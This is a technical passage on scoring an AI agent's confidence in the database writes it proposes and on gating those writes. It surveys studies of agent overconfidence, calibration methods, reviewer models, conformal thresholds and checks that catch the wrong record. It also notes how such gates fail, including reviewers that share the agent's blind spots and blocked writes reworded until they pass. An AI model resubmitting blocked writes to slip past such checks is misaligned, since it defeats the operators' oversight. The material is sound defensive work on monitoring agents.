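A coding agent's work is closer to writing to a persistent record, because it changes existing files. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must fix or extend real software, usually by editing several files. A second agent, running the same model, then estimated the probability that the work would pass the tests. It could read the files but couldn't run the code.

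The second agent gave estimates at different stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change, known as a patch. In another version, it saw the finished patch but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
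|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review of the patch, all three models predicted at least twice the success rate they achieved. Their estimates also separated good patches from bad ones slightly better before they saw the patch than after. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain this difference for each model, and GPT-5.2-Codex's score before seeing the patch could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. But the pattern appears in all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it expected a particular setting to be hard to identify. After seeing a plausible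 patch, it estimated 82%, and the patch failed.

The models' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but only Gemini's became better at distinguishing runs that succeeded from runs that failed, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell from 67% to 47%, while its AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53.

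Kaddour and colleagues' result is the opposite of the overconfidence that Lin and colleagues measured late in tasks, and of Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident while fixing bugs. But Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent, while the other two studies asked the agent doing the work. An operator can't assume that confidence drifts in a known direction during a task and apply a standard correction.

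Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. On one task, a patch that failed had added a single missing field to a list. In an ordinary review, the reviewer put the patch's chance of being correct at 85%. When asked to find bugs, the reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the field out, and lowered the estimate to 25%. Across the three models, a gate that accepted patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct would have let through 72% of the failed patches after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug-finding review. Asking for bugs raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52.

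GPT-5.2-Codex improved only by lowering its estimates in general. Its confidence fell by 11 points on patches that passed and by 12 on patches that failed. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points respectively, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that searching for bugs helped these two models tell failing patches from passing ones, though neither difference was statistically reliable.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that their predictions were right. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of them, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

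### What rescaling can't repair

If an agent is consistently overconfident, the obvious remedy is to lower its scores using past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which passes each score s through a fitted curve:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The numbers a and b are chosen so that the new scores match the results as closely as possible. This cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But the new scores are no better at picking out the good patches. As long as a is positive, the curve keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

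Because the original scores barely predict which patches will pass, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives almost every patch a score close to 35%, the overall success rate. At almost any threshold, a gate accepts either nearly all the patches or none, so selective prediction can't separate likely passes from likely failures.

The figure of 0.01 probably understates the error too. With 100 new tasks and a true success rate of 35%, chance alone would typically shift the observed rate by about 5 points, so even a perfect correction would usually show an error larger than 0.01.

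Lin and colleagues found an extreme case of this. Rescaling Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld made them nearly constant, which brought the ECE below 0.001 and the AUROC to 0.498, about chance. On HotpotQA, they varied the number of finished runs used to fit the rescaling. It improved calibration in about three quarters of repeated trials with 25 runs and in almost all trials with 200, but it didn't improve discrimination at any sample size.

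Rescaling is still worth doing because it corrects an inflated 73% to 35%, and an operator who sees 35% will know not to let the agent act alone. Separating good writes from bad ones requires new information about each case, which might come from a second look at the record, a test, or a separate predictor trained on past trajectories.

### The comparison nobody has published

The most direct test would measure one model's confidence in the same way on a set of questions and a set of record changes, then compare the results. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies differ in model, task and scoring method all at once, so comparing them can't show how much reliability is lost when a model goes from answering questions to changing records.

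Two studies come close to testing whether confidence measures that work on questions also work on tool calls. One, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026), found that uncertainty scores separated correct from incorrect tool calls with AUROCs of roughly 0.7–0.8, similar to published results on questions. However, methods that compare several sampled outputs lost the advantage they have over other methods on questions.

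*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) applies confidence methods designed for single answers to whole trajectories. Five models worked on simulated tasks: 200 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, and 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, covering an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Some of the tasks were graded partly by the final state of a database.

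One method asks a model whether its own trajectory succeeded and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as its confidence. This worked well on BFCL, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85, but on the airline tasks the AUROCs ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, yet their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66 respectively. Two models that do a job equally well can therefore differ greatly in how trustworthy their confidence is. The individual airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

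Scores based on word probabilities were even less stable. To score a whole trajectory, an operator has to combine the scores of its steps, for example by taking the average or the lowest. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the AUROC was 0.73 with one method of combining them and 0.23 with another. Of the 240 combinations of model, task and scoring rule, 91 did worse than chance. Testing on questions would never reveal this problem, because a question has only one step to score.

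Repeating the task three more times and comparing the runs was often the strongest method, scoring as high as 0.87. But it scored only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, where the model failed so often that most comparisons were between two failed runs.

Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that operators should retest a confidence method for each model and each kind of work before relying on it. Their tests scored completed trajectories, after any database changes had been made. A gate needs the score earlier, after the agent proposes a change but before it is committed.

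## Estimating and testing confidence in the writes an agent proposes

When the clerical agent proposes a new address for J. Silva, the gate has the employee's request, the search results and the call the agent would make. It may also have the probabilities the model assigned to each part of that call. Researchers have turned this information into a confidence score in five main ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Extra cost per write | Typical failure |
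|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt asking for a number | The model's own estimate | One short reply | Too high, and similar for right and wrong writes |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities behind the call | The probability of the call as written | Almost none | High for a well-formed call to the wrong record |
| Repeated samples | Further versions of the call, not executed | A measure of disagreement | Several more replies | Every version contains the same mistake |
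| Internal signals | Access to the model's internal activity, and labelled past calls | An estimated probability that the call is wrong | Almost none after training | Misses many wrong calls |
| Trajectory predictor | A log of the run, and labelled past runs | An estimated probability that the run succeeds | Almost none after training | Unreliable on new tasks or new agents |

### Scoring a single call

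Asking the model for its confidence is the easiest method and can be used with any model, but it has performed poorly on agents, as the previous section described. It also performed poorly in a more recent comparison, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which asked agents for their confidence after each task. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.121 on short factual questions but 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and the AUROC was 0.655 and 0.614 respectively.

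As a model writes a call, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole call. Suppose the address update has 30 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 1 to 29 of them and 0.5 to the digit that distinguishes the two Silvas' customer numbers. The product and the lowest single probability are both 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.977, so a gate that used the mean would miss the uncertainty about the customer.

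Ye and colleagues compared these three scores on function calls by eight open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Across all tasks that had a correct call, the product had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the lowest probability and 0.71 for the average. The average greatly overestimated accuracy, while the product underestimated it.

The product falls whenever the model splits probability between alternatives, even harmless ones such as single and double quotation marks. Ye and colleagues therefore kept only the tokens that specify the function, its arguments and their values. This reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. AUROC also rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but that could be chance. Holding back the 30% of calls with the lowest scores raised the accuracy of the remaining calls from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks, and from 79% to 86% on tasks that needed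 several calls and offered several functions. Even 96% is below the 98.2% needed to change a delivery address without notifying the customer.

Many agents write out some reasoning before the call, which can also hide uncertainty. If the agent has already written that it will update the customer on Mill Road, the customer number follows from that sentence and will have a probability close to 1, however arbitrary the choice of customer was.

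### Repeating the call

A gate can have the model write the call several more times, without executing any of the versions, and check whether they agree. A common measure is semantic entropy, which groups versions that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of versions in group j. If seven of ten versions update the Silva on Mill Road and three update the one on Harbour Street, H is 0.61. If all ten choose the same customer, H is 0.

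A score of 0 shows that the answers agree, but they can all be wrong. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), a model that gives the same wrong answer five times gets the same perfect score as one that is right five times. An agent that always picks the first customer in a list would also pass this test when that customer is the wrong Silva.

Function calls are especially prone to this problem because their fixed format leaves little room for variation. Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 in function calls and 0.71 in answers to factual questions. Ten samples fell into an average of 3.4 groups for function calls and 6.4 for the questions. In one case, a model added an argument, "year=1882", that the task didn't call for. All the sampled calls included this mistake and had the same meaning, so their entropy was 0. The token "year" had a noticeably lower probability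 than most of the others, so the product of the token probabilities still gave some sign of the error.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 on the combined tasks, or 0.74 when the order of arguments was ignored in comparing calls. With 30 samples instead of 10, it matched the simple product on tasks that had a correct call, but this required a lot of extra computing, whereas the product requires almost none.

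If the gate repeats only the final update, every sample keeps the model's earlier choice of customer. If the gate starts again from the search results, the model could choose the other Silva.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity while it writes a call is a long list of numbers, and a small classifier can learn which patterns in them go with mistakes. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) took these numbers from the model's last layer at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They trained a classifier for each of three open models on calls to tools such as loan and body mass calculators, and counted a call as wrong if it didn't match a reference call.

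For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier labeled 86% of calls correctly, compared with the 76% that would have come from approving every call. It caught only 53% of the wrong calls. Used as a gate, it would have reduced the error rate from 24% to about 13%. For Qwen-7B, it labeled 74% of calls correctly, which is worse than the 83% from approving every call.

Healy and colleagues conclude that their classifier catches more wrong calls than repeated sampling does, but their 86% figure for GPT-OSS-20B averages over right and wrong calls. Of the wrong calls alone, the classifier caught 53%, while checking whether three samples agreed caught 79%, with almost no false alarms. The classifier's advantage is speed, since it doesn't require running the model again.

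*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, combines the two ideas. During training, the model generates several solutions to each problem, and a classifier learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether they will disagree. After training, a single reading of that activity replaces the repeated samples, and the operator can take it before the model writes anything. But the classifier shares a weakness with repeated sampling, because it is not trained to flag a mistake that the model would make every time.

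### Combining the signals

*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these signals. The filter has the model write each call two to five times. It measures how much the versions differ in their text, token probabilities and internal activity, then passes these measurements to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. If the estimated uncertainty is above a threshold, the system replaces the call with "I don't know".

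The score is (C − I)/N, where C is the number of correct calls, I the number of incorrect ones and N the total, so abstaining counts as 0. The table gives the scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on five of the eight test sets.

| Test set | No filter | Text only | Text and token probabilities | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen (varied function calls) | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
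| No suitable function available | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| One Python function | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| Several functions and calls | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| One Java function | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.000 | −0.010 |

Token probabilities added a good deal on most sets, but internal activity added very little. An operator who can get token probabilities through an API therefore loses little without access to the model's internals.

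Two features of the experiment probably make the filter look better than it would on an operator's own writes. Broecker and colleagues counted a group of repeated calls as correct only if every call in it was correct. When the versions disagree, at least one is usually wrong, so disagreement predicts an incorrect group almost by definition. They also made their training questions by rewording questions from four of the test sets, including the Python set and the one with several functions and calls, so the training and test questions share the same functions and expected calls. APIGen is a fairer test because its calls come from elsewhere.

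The scoring rule also corresponds to a threshold of only 0.5, far too low for an address change. Broecker and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty for a wrong call is a simplification that users can adjust.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

A score that covers the whole run could also detect a problem in the search step, where two customers matched the name. Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, computes 48 features from the token probabilities at every step.

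- Nineteen describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, for example the average change and the largest drop.
- Fourteen describe the first and last steps.
- Ten describe how much the probabilities vary within a step.
- Five describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length.

The features go into a logistic model, which multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

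confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

This is the curve used in Platt scaling, but with 48 inputs instead of one, so it can also change how the runs rank. Fitting the weights takes under a second, and scoring a run takes under a millisecond. Most of the work is collecting several hundred runs and labelling each as a success or a failure. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because larger ones tend to overfit small datasets. In their tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks gave much less stable results.

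The tests covered eight benchmarks and used agents that could search the web and run Python code. The table shows a version that drops the less useful features, leaving between 5 and 23 on average.

| Benchmark | Task | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
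| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Research tasks using several tools | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The method improved calibration much more than discrimination. On HLE, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The predictor mostly learned how often the agent fails on such questions, and it still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

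Every task in the eight benchmarks ends in an answer, which a language model compared with a reference, and none involves changing a record. The scores are also for finished runs, whereas a gate would have to compute the features from only the steps up to the proposed write. Zhang and colleagues support that use with a theoretical argument, not an experiment.

### Moving a predictor to new tasks

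An operator who launches an agent on a new job has no labelled runs for it, so a predictor that still worked after being trained on other jobs would help. Zhang and colleagues trained predictors on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another. They also trained one on all the benchmarks except GAIA and applied it to GAIA.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE: trained on the target | ECE: transferred | AUROC: trained on the target | AUROC: transferred |
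|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

Confidence predictors transferred well between similar tasks but failed badly between some others. The predictor trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its confidence was off by about 50 percentage points. Rescaling the confidence using a modest set of labelled runs from the new task could correct that error. On GPQA the ranking also got worse, which rescaling can't fix.

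Zhang and colleagues present the GAIA result as a step towards a general predictor for agents, because the predictor trained without GAIA had a lower ECE there than the one trained on it. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every run a confidence of 50%.

### Moving a predictor to new agents

Operators also replace the model behind an agent, often several times a year. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined how well a predictor works on a new agent when the tasks stay the same. The data came from ten coding agents that each attempted the same 500 software problems. The predictor used the text of the agent's actions and the tool results, so it needed no token probabilities. During a run, it could predict success or failure once its confidence reached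 95%; otherwise it made no prediction.

Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each agent. It made a prediction on 2,822 of 4,989 runs, and 184 of the predictions were wrong. Predictions of success were overconfident by 1.9 points on average. On 235 gpt-5-mini runs, however, the predictor's confidence in success averaged about 97%, but only 78% of the runs succeeded.

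gpt-5-mini succeeds less often than the other agents, but this explained only a small part of the gap, which fell from 18.6 to 14.2 points when corrected for its overall success rate. The gap might also have arisen because each agent was scored by a slightly different predictor, so Cao left out two agents at a time and applied one predictor to both. The typical difference in calibration between the two was 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure, both below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a general problem.

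Predictions of success for gpt-5-mini were overconfident by 13.8 points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were overconfident by 11.1 points. Both errors persisted whichever other agent was left out, and both appeared in each half of the tasks. The gpt-5-mini error is more dangerous for a gate because it would let bad work through, whereas the Claude Opus 4.6 error would block good work. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 didn't help, as the gap for gpt-5-mini widened from 11.3 to 17.0 points.

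Cao couldn't establish whether these errors come from the agents or from this set of problems. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the predictor never reached 95% confidence in success for gpt-5-mini, so there were no such predictions to check. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times with a gap of 6.2 points, but 45 predictions are too few to rule out a gap of zero.

An operator can't tell from the audit in advance which agent will be the exception. The average over all ten agents looked fine, but a company using gpt-5-mini would have had a gate that was wrong on about one in five approvals. Cao recommends checking the predictor's decisions directly on each new agent before relying on them.

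### Testing a score on proposed writes

No confidence score has a track record on database changes that would justify adopting it untested, so the operator has to test candidate scores on the writes the agent proposes. The operator can do this before the agent changes anything.

1. Run the agent on real requests, but replace each tool that writes with one that only logs the proposed write. Save the request, the tool results, the current state of the record and every candidate score. If later steps depend on the write, let the agent work on a copy of the database.
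2. Draw a random sample of the proposed writes and have people label each as right or wrong, without seeing the scores. They need to check the intent, the target, the values, the current state of the record and the permission.
3. Separate the labelled writes by type, such as changes of address, refunds and deletions.
4. For each type, sort the writes from most to least confident and plot the number of wrong writes against the number accepted.
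5. Choose a threshold using one part of the sample, then count the errors above that threshold in the other part.

Testing each type of write separately matters because a pooled result can make a useless score look good. Suppose an agent adds 100 tags, of which 99 are right, and merges 100 pairs of duplicate files, of which 70 are right. A score that gives every tag 0.99 and every merge 0.70 can't separate right from wrong writes within either type, so its AUROC is 0.5 for each. Over all 200 writes, its AUROC is 0.78. Pooling may also have raised the result for Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which reached 0.843 on runs from seven benchmarks combined, higher than on any single benchmark.

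The slope of the curve in step 4 is the error rate of the writes around that point. For a delivery address, the operator should stop accepting writes where the curve starts to rise by more than about 1.8 wrong writes per hundred. Step 5 uses fresh cases for the same reason the ticket study did. Broecker and colleagues chose their threshold on the data they had used to train the filter, and acknowledged that the threshold might fit those data too closely.

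### Labelling what the gate blocked

Once a gate is running, the writes it committed are the easiest to label because they are in the database. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 address changes, and the gate commits 700 and blocks 300. Reviewers check the 700 committed changes and find 7 wrong, an error rate of 1%. Nobody checks the 300 blocked changes, of which 60 were wrong and 240 were right.

The operator may wrongly conclude that the agent is 99% reliable and doesn't need the gate. Removing the gate would raise the number of wrong writes from 7 to 67. The operator also can't see that the gate is holding back four good writes for every bad one, or work out what a lower threshold would do. Retraining a predictor on the committed writes would also leave out the cases that caused the most doubt.

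Reviewers should therefore label some blocked writes too. They can sample blocked writes at a higher rate than committed ones if they weight the labels to correct for it. For example, if they label one in ten committed writes and one in two blocked writes, they should count each committed write they label ten times and each blocked one twice.

### How many labelled writes are enough

A clean test can still be too small. If the true error rate is r and the writes are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n writes is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

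(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, this gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 clean writes, the error rate could still be about 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.2% takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 clean deletions, the number mentioned earlier.

The table shows roughly how many accepted writes of each type an operator needs to label to show that the error rate is below the break-even level calculated earlier. A single error among the labeled writes raises that number considerably.

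| Write | Break-even error rate | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address, customer notified | 9.1% | 33 | 52 | 69 |
| Delivery address | 1.8% | 167 | 263 | 349 |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,380 | 3,150 |

These figures are minimums, since an operator would want to do better than break even. They also count only accepted writes, so if a gate accepts 40% of deletions, it takes 3,750 proposals to get 1,500 accepted deletions.

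The writes must also be independent. If an agent misreads a column heading in a spreadsheet and updates 1,500 customer records from it, the operator has in effect observed one decision. Labelling a few writes from each of many requests is therefore more informative than labelling every write from a few requests.

Label accuracy also limits what a test can show. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge and found that it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, which is adequate for comparing methods on HLE. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good writes would report about 75 errors in 1,500 correct deletions. People can recheck those 75, but the judge may also approve bad writes, which nobody will recheck. When the permitted error rate is very low, people need to label the whole sample.

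### What the statistical guarantees cover

Several methods account for this arithmetic when setting the threshold. Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold or a range of answers, with a guarantee that holds even if the confidence score is poor. The original versions produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set is little use to an agent that has to make one change, so recent versions instead limit the error rate among accepted outputs.

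*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method of this kind for answering questions. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, such as 1.8%, and lists candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each threshold, the method calculates an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted cases. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this limit below the maximum. If none qualifies, it reports that it can't meet the target. The guarantee holds even if the score separates correct from incorrect answers poorly, but the method will then accept few cases or none.

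Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance, so each has to pass a stricter test. With 20 candidates and an overall confidence of 95%, each needs a confidence of 99.75%, which raises the number of clean deletions required from 1,500 to about 3,000. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode omits this correction and takes its thresholds from the labelled data, so an operator should follow their proof instead. An operator can avoid the stricter test by choosing one threshold on one part of the sample and testing it once on another part, which then needs only 1,500 clean deletions.

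The choice of formula for the upper limit makes an even larger difference. Dong and Shinnou offer the Clopper–Pearson limit and the Hoeffding limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit is exact for counts of right and wrong cases, and gives the 3/n rule when there are no errors. The Hoeffding limit adds √(log(1/γ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where γ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. It is simpler, but it would take about 375,000 cases without an error to show an error rate below 0.2%.

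No method can avoid holding writes back if the agent makes too many mistakes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the minimum. If μ is the agent's error rate and α is the permitted rate, the share of cases held back must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If an agent gets 10% of its proposed address changes wrong, and at most 1.8% of the changes it writes may be wrong, it must hold back at least 8.4% of its proposals. This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, so that only wrong changes are held back. A real gate will hold back more. An operator can calculate this minimum before building anything.

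Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names from text, filling in structured records and answering questions. With error limits of up to 20%, the best of three statistical methods could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. In most of the others, the models were wrong too often.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones and that the model stays the same. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another with an error rate above the limit, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each output did no better. It also needs feedback on every accepted output, which is missing when a wrong write goes unnoticed.

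A new model version, a changed tool or a new kind of request can each break the assumption that an agent's new writes resemble those used to test the threshold. The gate can also break it if the agent may reword a blocked write and submit it again, because some bad writes will pass on the third or fourth attempt. A threshold tested only on first attempts carries no guarantee for retries, so the gate should treat them as a separate type of write or refuse them.

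Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted writes. Suppose a gate accepts 1,000 address changes. For 900 of them, confidence is well above the threshold, and 2 of those are wrong. For the other 100, confidence is only just above it, and 10 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.2%, below the limit of 1.8%, even though the error rate just above the threshold is 10%.

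| Accepted writes | Number | Wrong | Error rate | Net value at 54.5 per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the threshold | 900 | 2 | 0.2% | +789 |
| Just above the threshold | 100 | 10 | 10% | −455 |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | +334 |

Blocking the 100 borderline writes would more than double the value of the gate. A method that maximises coverage within a limit on the average error rate will tend to accept them, because the safe writes keep the average low enough to allow some bad ones. The operator should therefore measure the error rate just above the threshold separately, and raise the threshold until those writes are worth making too. This requires more labels from the narrow band where they are hardest to collect. For example, showing that borderline address changes are wrong less than 1.8% of the time requires about 167 labelled cases from that band, with no errors among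 them.

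## Checking a write before it is committed

When an agent's confidence in a write is below the required threshold, it may only need more evidence. It may not have checked how many customers match a name, or may not know that a colleague edited the file a minute ago. Software can check both before anything changes. The full sequence for J. Silva's address has seven steps.

1. Read the target record. The software searches for every customer called J. Silva and finds two, so the agent needs something that separates them. The employee says that this one lives near the harbour, which fits only customer 2071, on Harbour Street.
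2. Trace each value to its source. The customer number must come from the search results, and "22 Station Road" from the employee's message.
3. Preview the change. The software applies the update to a copy and lists the differences, which should be one address in one file.
4. Test the change against the rules. The employee must have permission to edit customer files, and the postcode must belong to Station Road.
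5. Confirm that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it. If a colleague has entered a newer address, the agent has to start again.
6. Commit the change, in the same database operation as step 5 so that nothing can happen in between.
7. Read the file back and compare it with the preview.

Searching for every match would have stopped the original mistake at step 1. The later steps catch other mistakes, such as a mistyped house number or an update that overwrites a colleague's work.

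### How much a check is worth

Suppose 90% of an agent's proposed address changes are right. A check catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 proposals, 855 right ones and 20 wrong ones pass, so a write that passes is right with a probability of 855/875, or 0.977. If p is the confidence before the check, r the share of right writes that pass and w the share of wrong writes that pass, then

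new confidence = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

A second check with the same error rates raises confidence to 0.995 if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table uses the earlier loss of 54.5 units for a wrong address when the system doesn't notify the customer.

| Checks | Right writes passed | Wrong writes passed | Confidence after passing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0.900 | −4,550 |
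| One | 855 | 20 | 0.977 | −235 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 812 | 4 | 0.995 | +594 |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 812 | 20 | 0.976 | −278 |

One check is enough for an address change with notification, where the threshold is 0.909. Without notification the threshold is 0.982, so the change needs a second check. If the second check misses every wrong write that the first missed, its only effect is to reject another 43 good writes.

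Two checks that read the same data often miss the same errors. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, using simulated jobs such as restarting a program or changing someone's access rights. Small language models checked each proposed action, often against outdated data. One model reading the same data source as the agent approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals. The researchers then added a second check and let a proposal through only if both approved it.

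| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved by both |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Asking the same model again about the same data barely helped. If the two checks had made independent mistakes, both would have approved only about 57% of the unsafe proposals. Changing the data source helped much more than changing the model, except when every source was out of date. In those cases, even two different models with different sources both approved 41.4% of the unsafe proposals.

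These checks were weak, though. When it read the independent source, the better of the two models approved 37.3% of unsafe proposals and rejected 26.5% of safe ones. By the formula above, an approval from it would raise a confidence of 0.90 to only 0.947. The other model rejected most safe proposals as well as most unsafe ones, which partly explains the 22.9%. With that combination, the agents safely completed 27.5% of tasks, compared with 55.7% with no check. The benefit of an independent source also disappeared on a set of questions about financial tables, which the small models couldn't check competently.

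An operator who adds a second model as a reviewer, like the bug-finding reviewer for coding agents, should have it fetch the record independently. If the agent's search index is missing one of two customers named Silva, a reviewer that reads the same search results will miss that customer too.

### Finding the right record

An agent can choose the right tool and still use it on the wrong record. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave agents 60 tasks with ambiguous targets, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. No agent chose the wrong tool, but those that acted directly used the wrong record in 24–26% of runs. Blocking each call until the agent had identified every required record eliminated these errors. Agents finished fewer tasks directly as a result, because they stopped when the target was unclear.

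Whether an agent notices a second match depends heavily on what the search tool returns. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and varied the search results. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead without asking.

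| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search count included a second matching record, the newest models always opened that record and then never acted. But when the search returned only the first record and no count, they acted almost as often as when only one record matched. A better model can't fix this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between one match and two, then until it asks a question, it will act equally often in both cases. An operator therefore has to make the search tool return every match, or at least a count.

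The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail customer service benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then changed the lookup to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer, as long as the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

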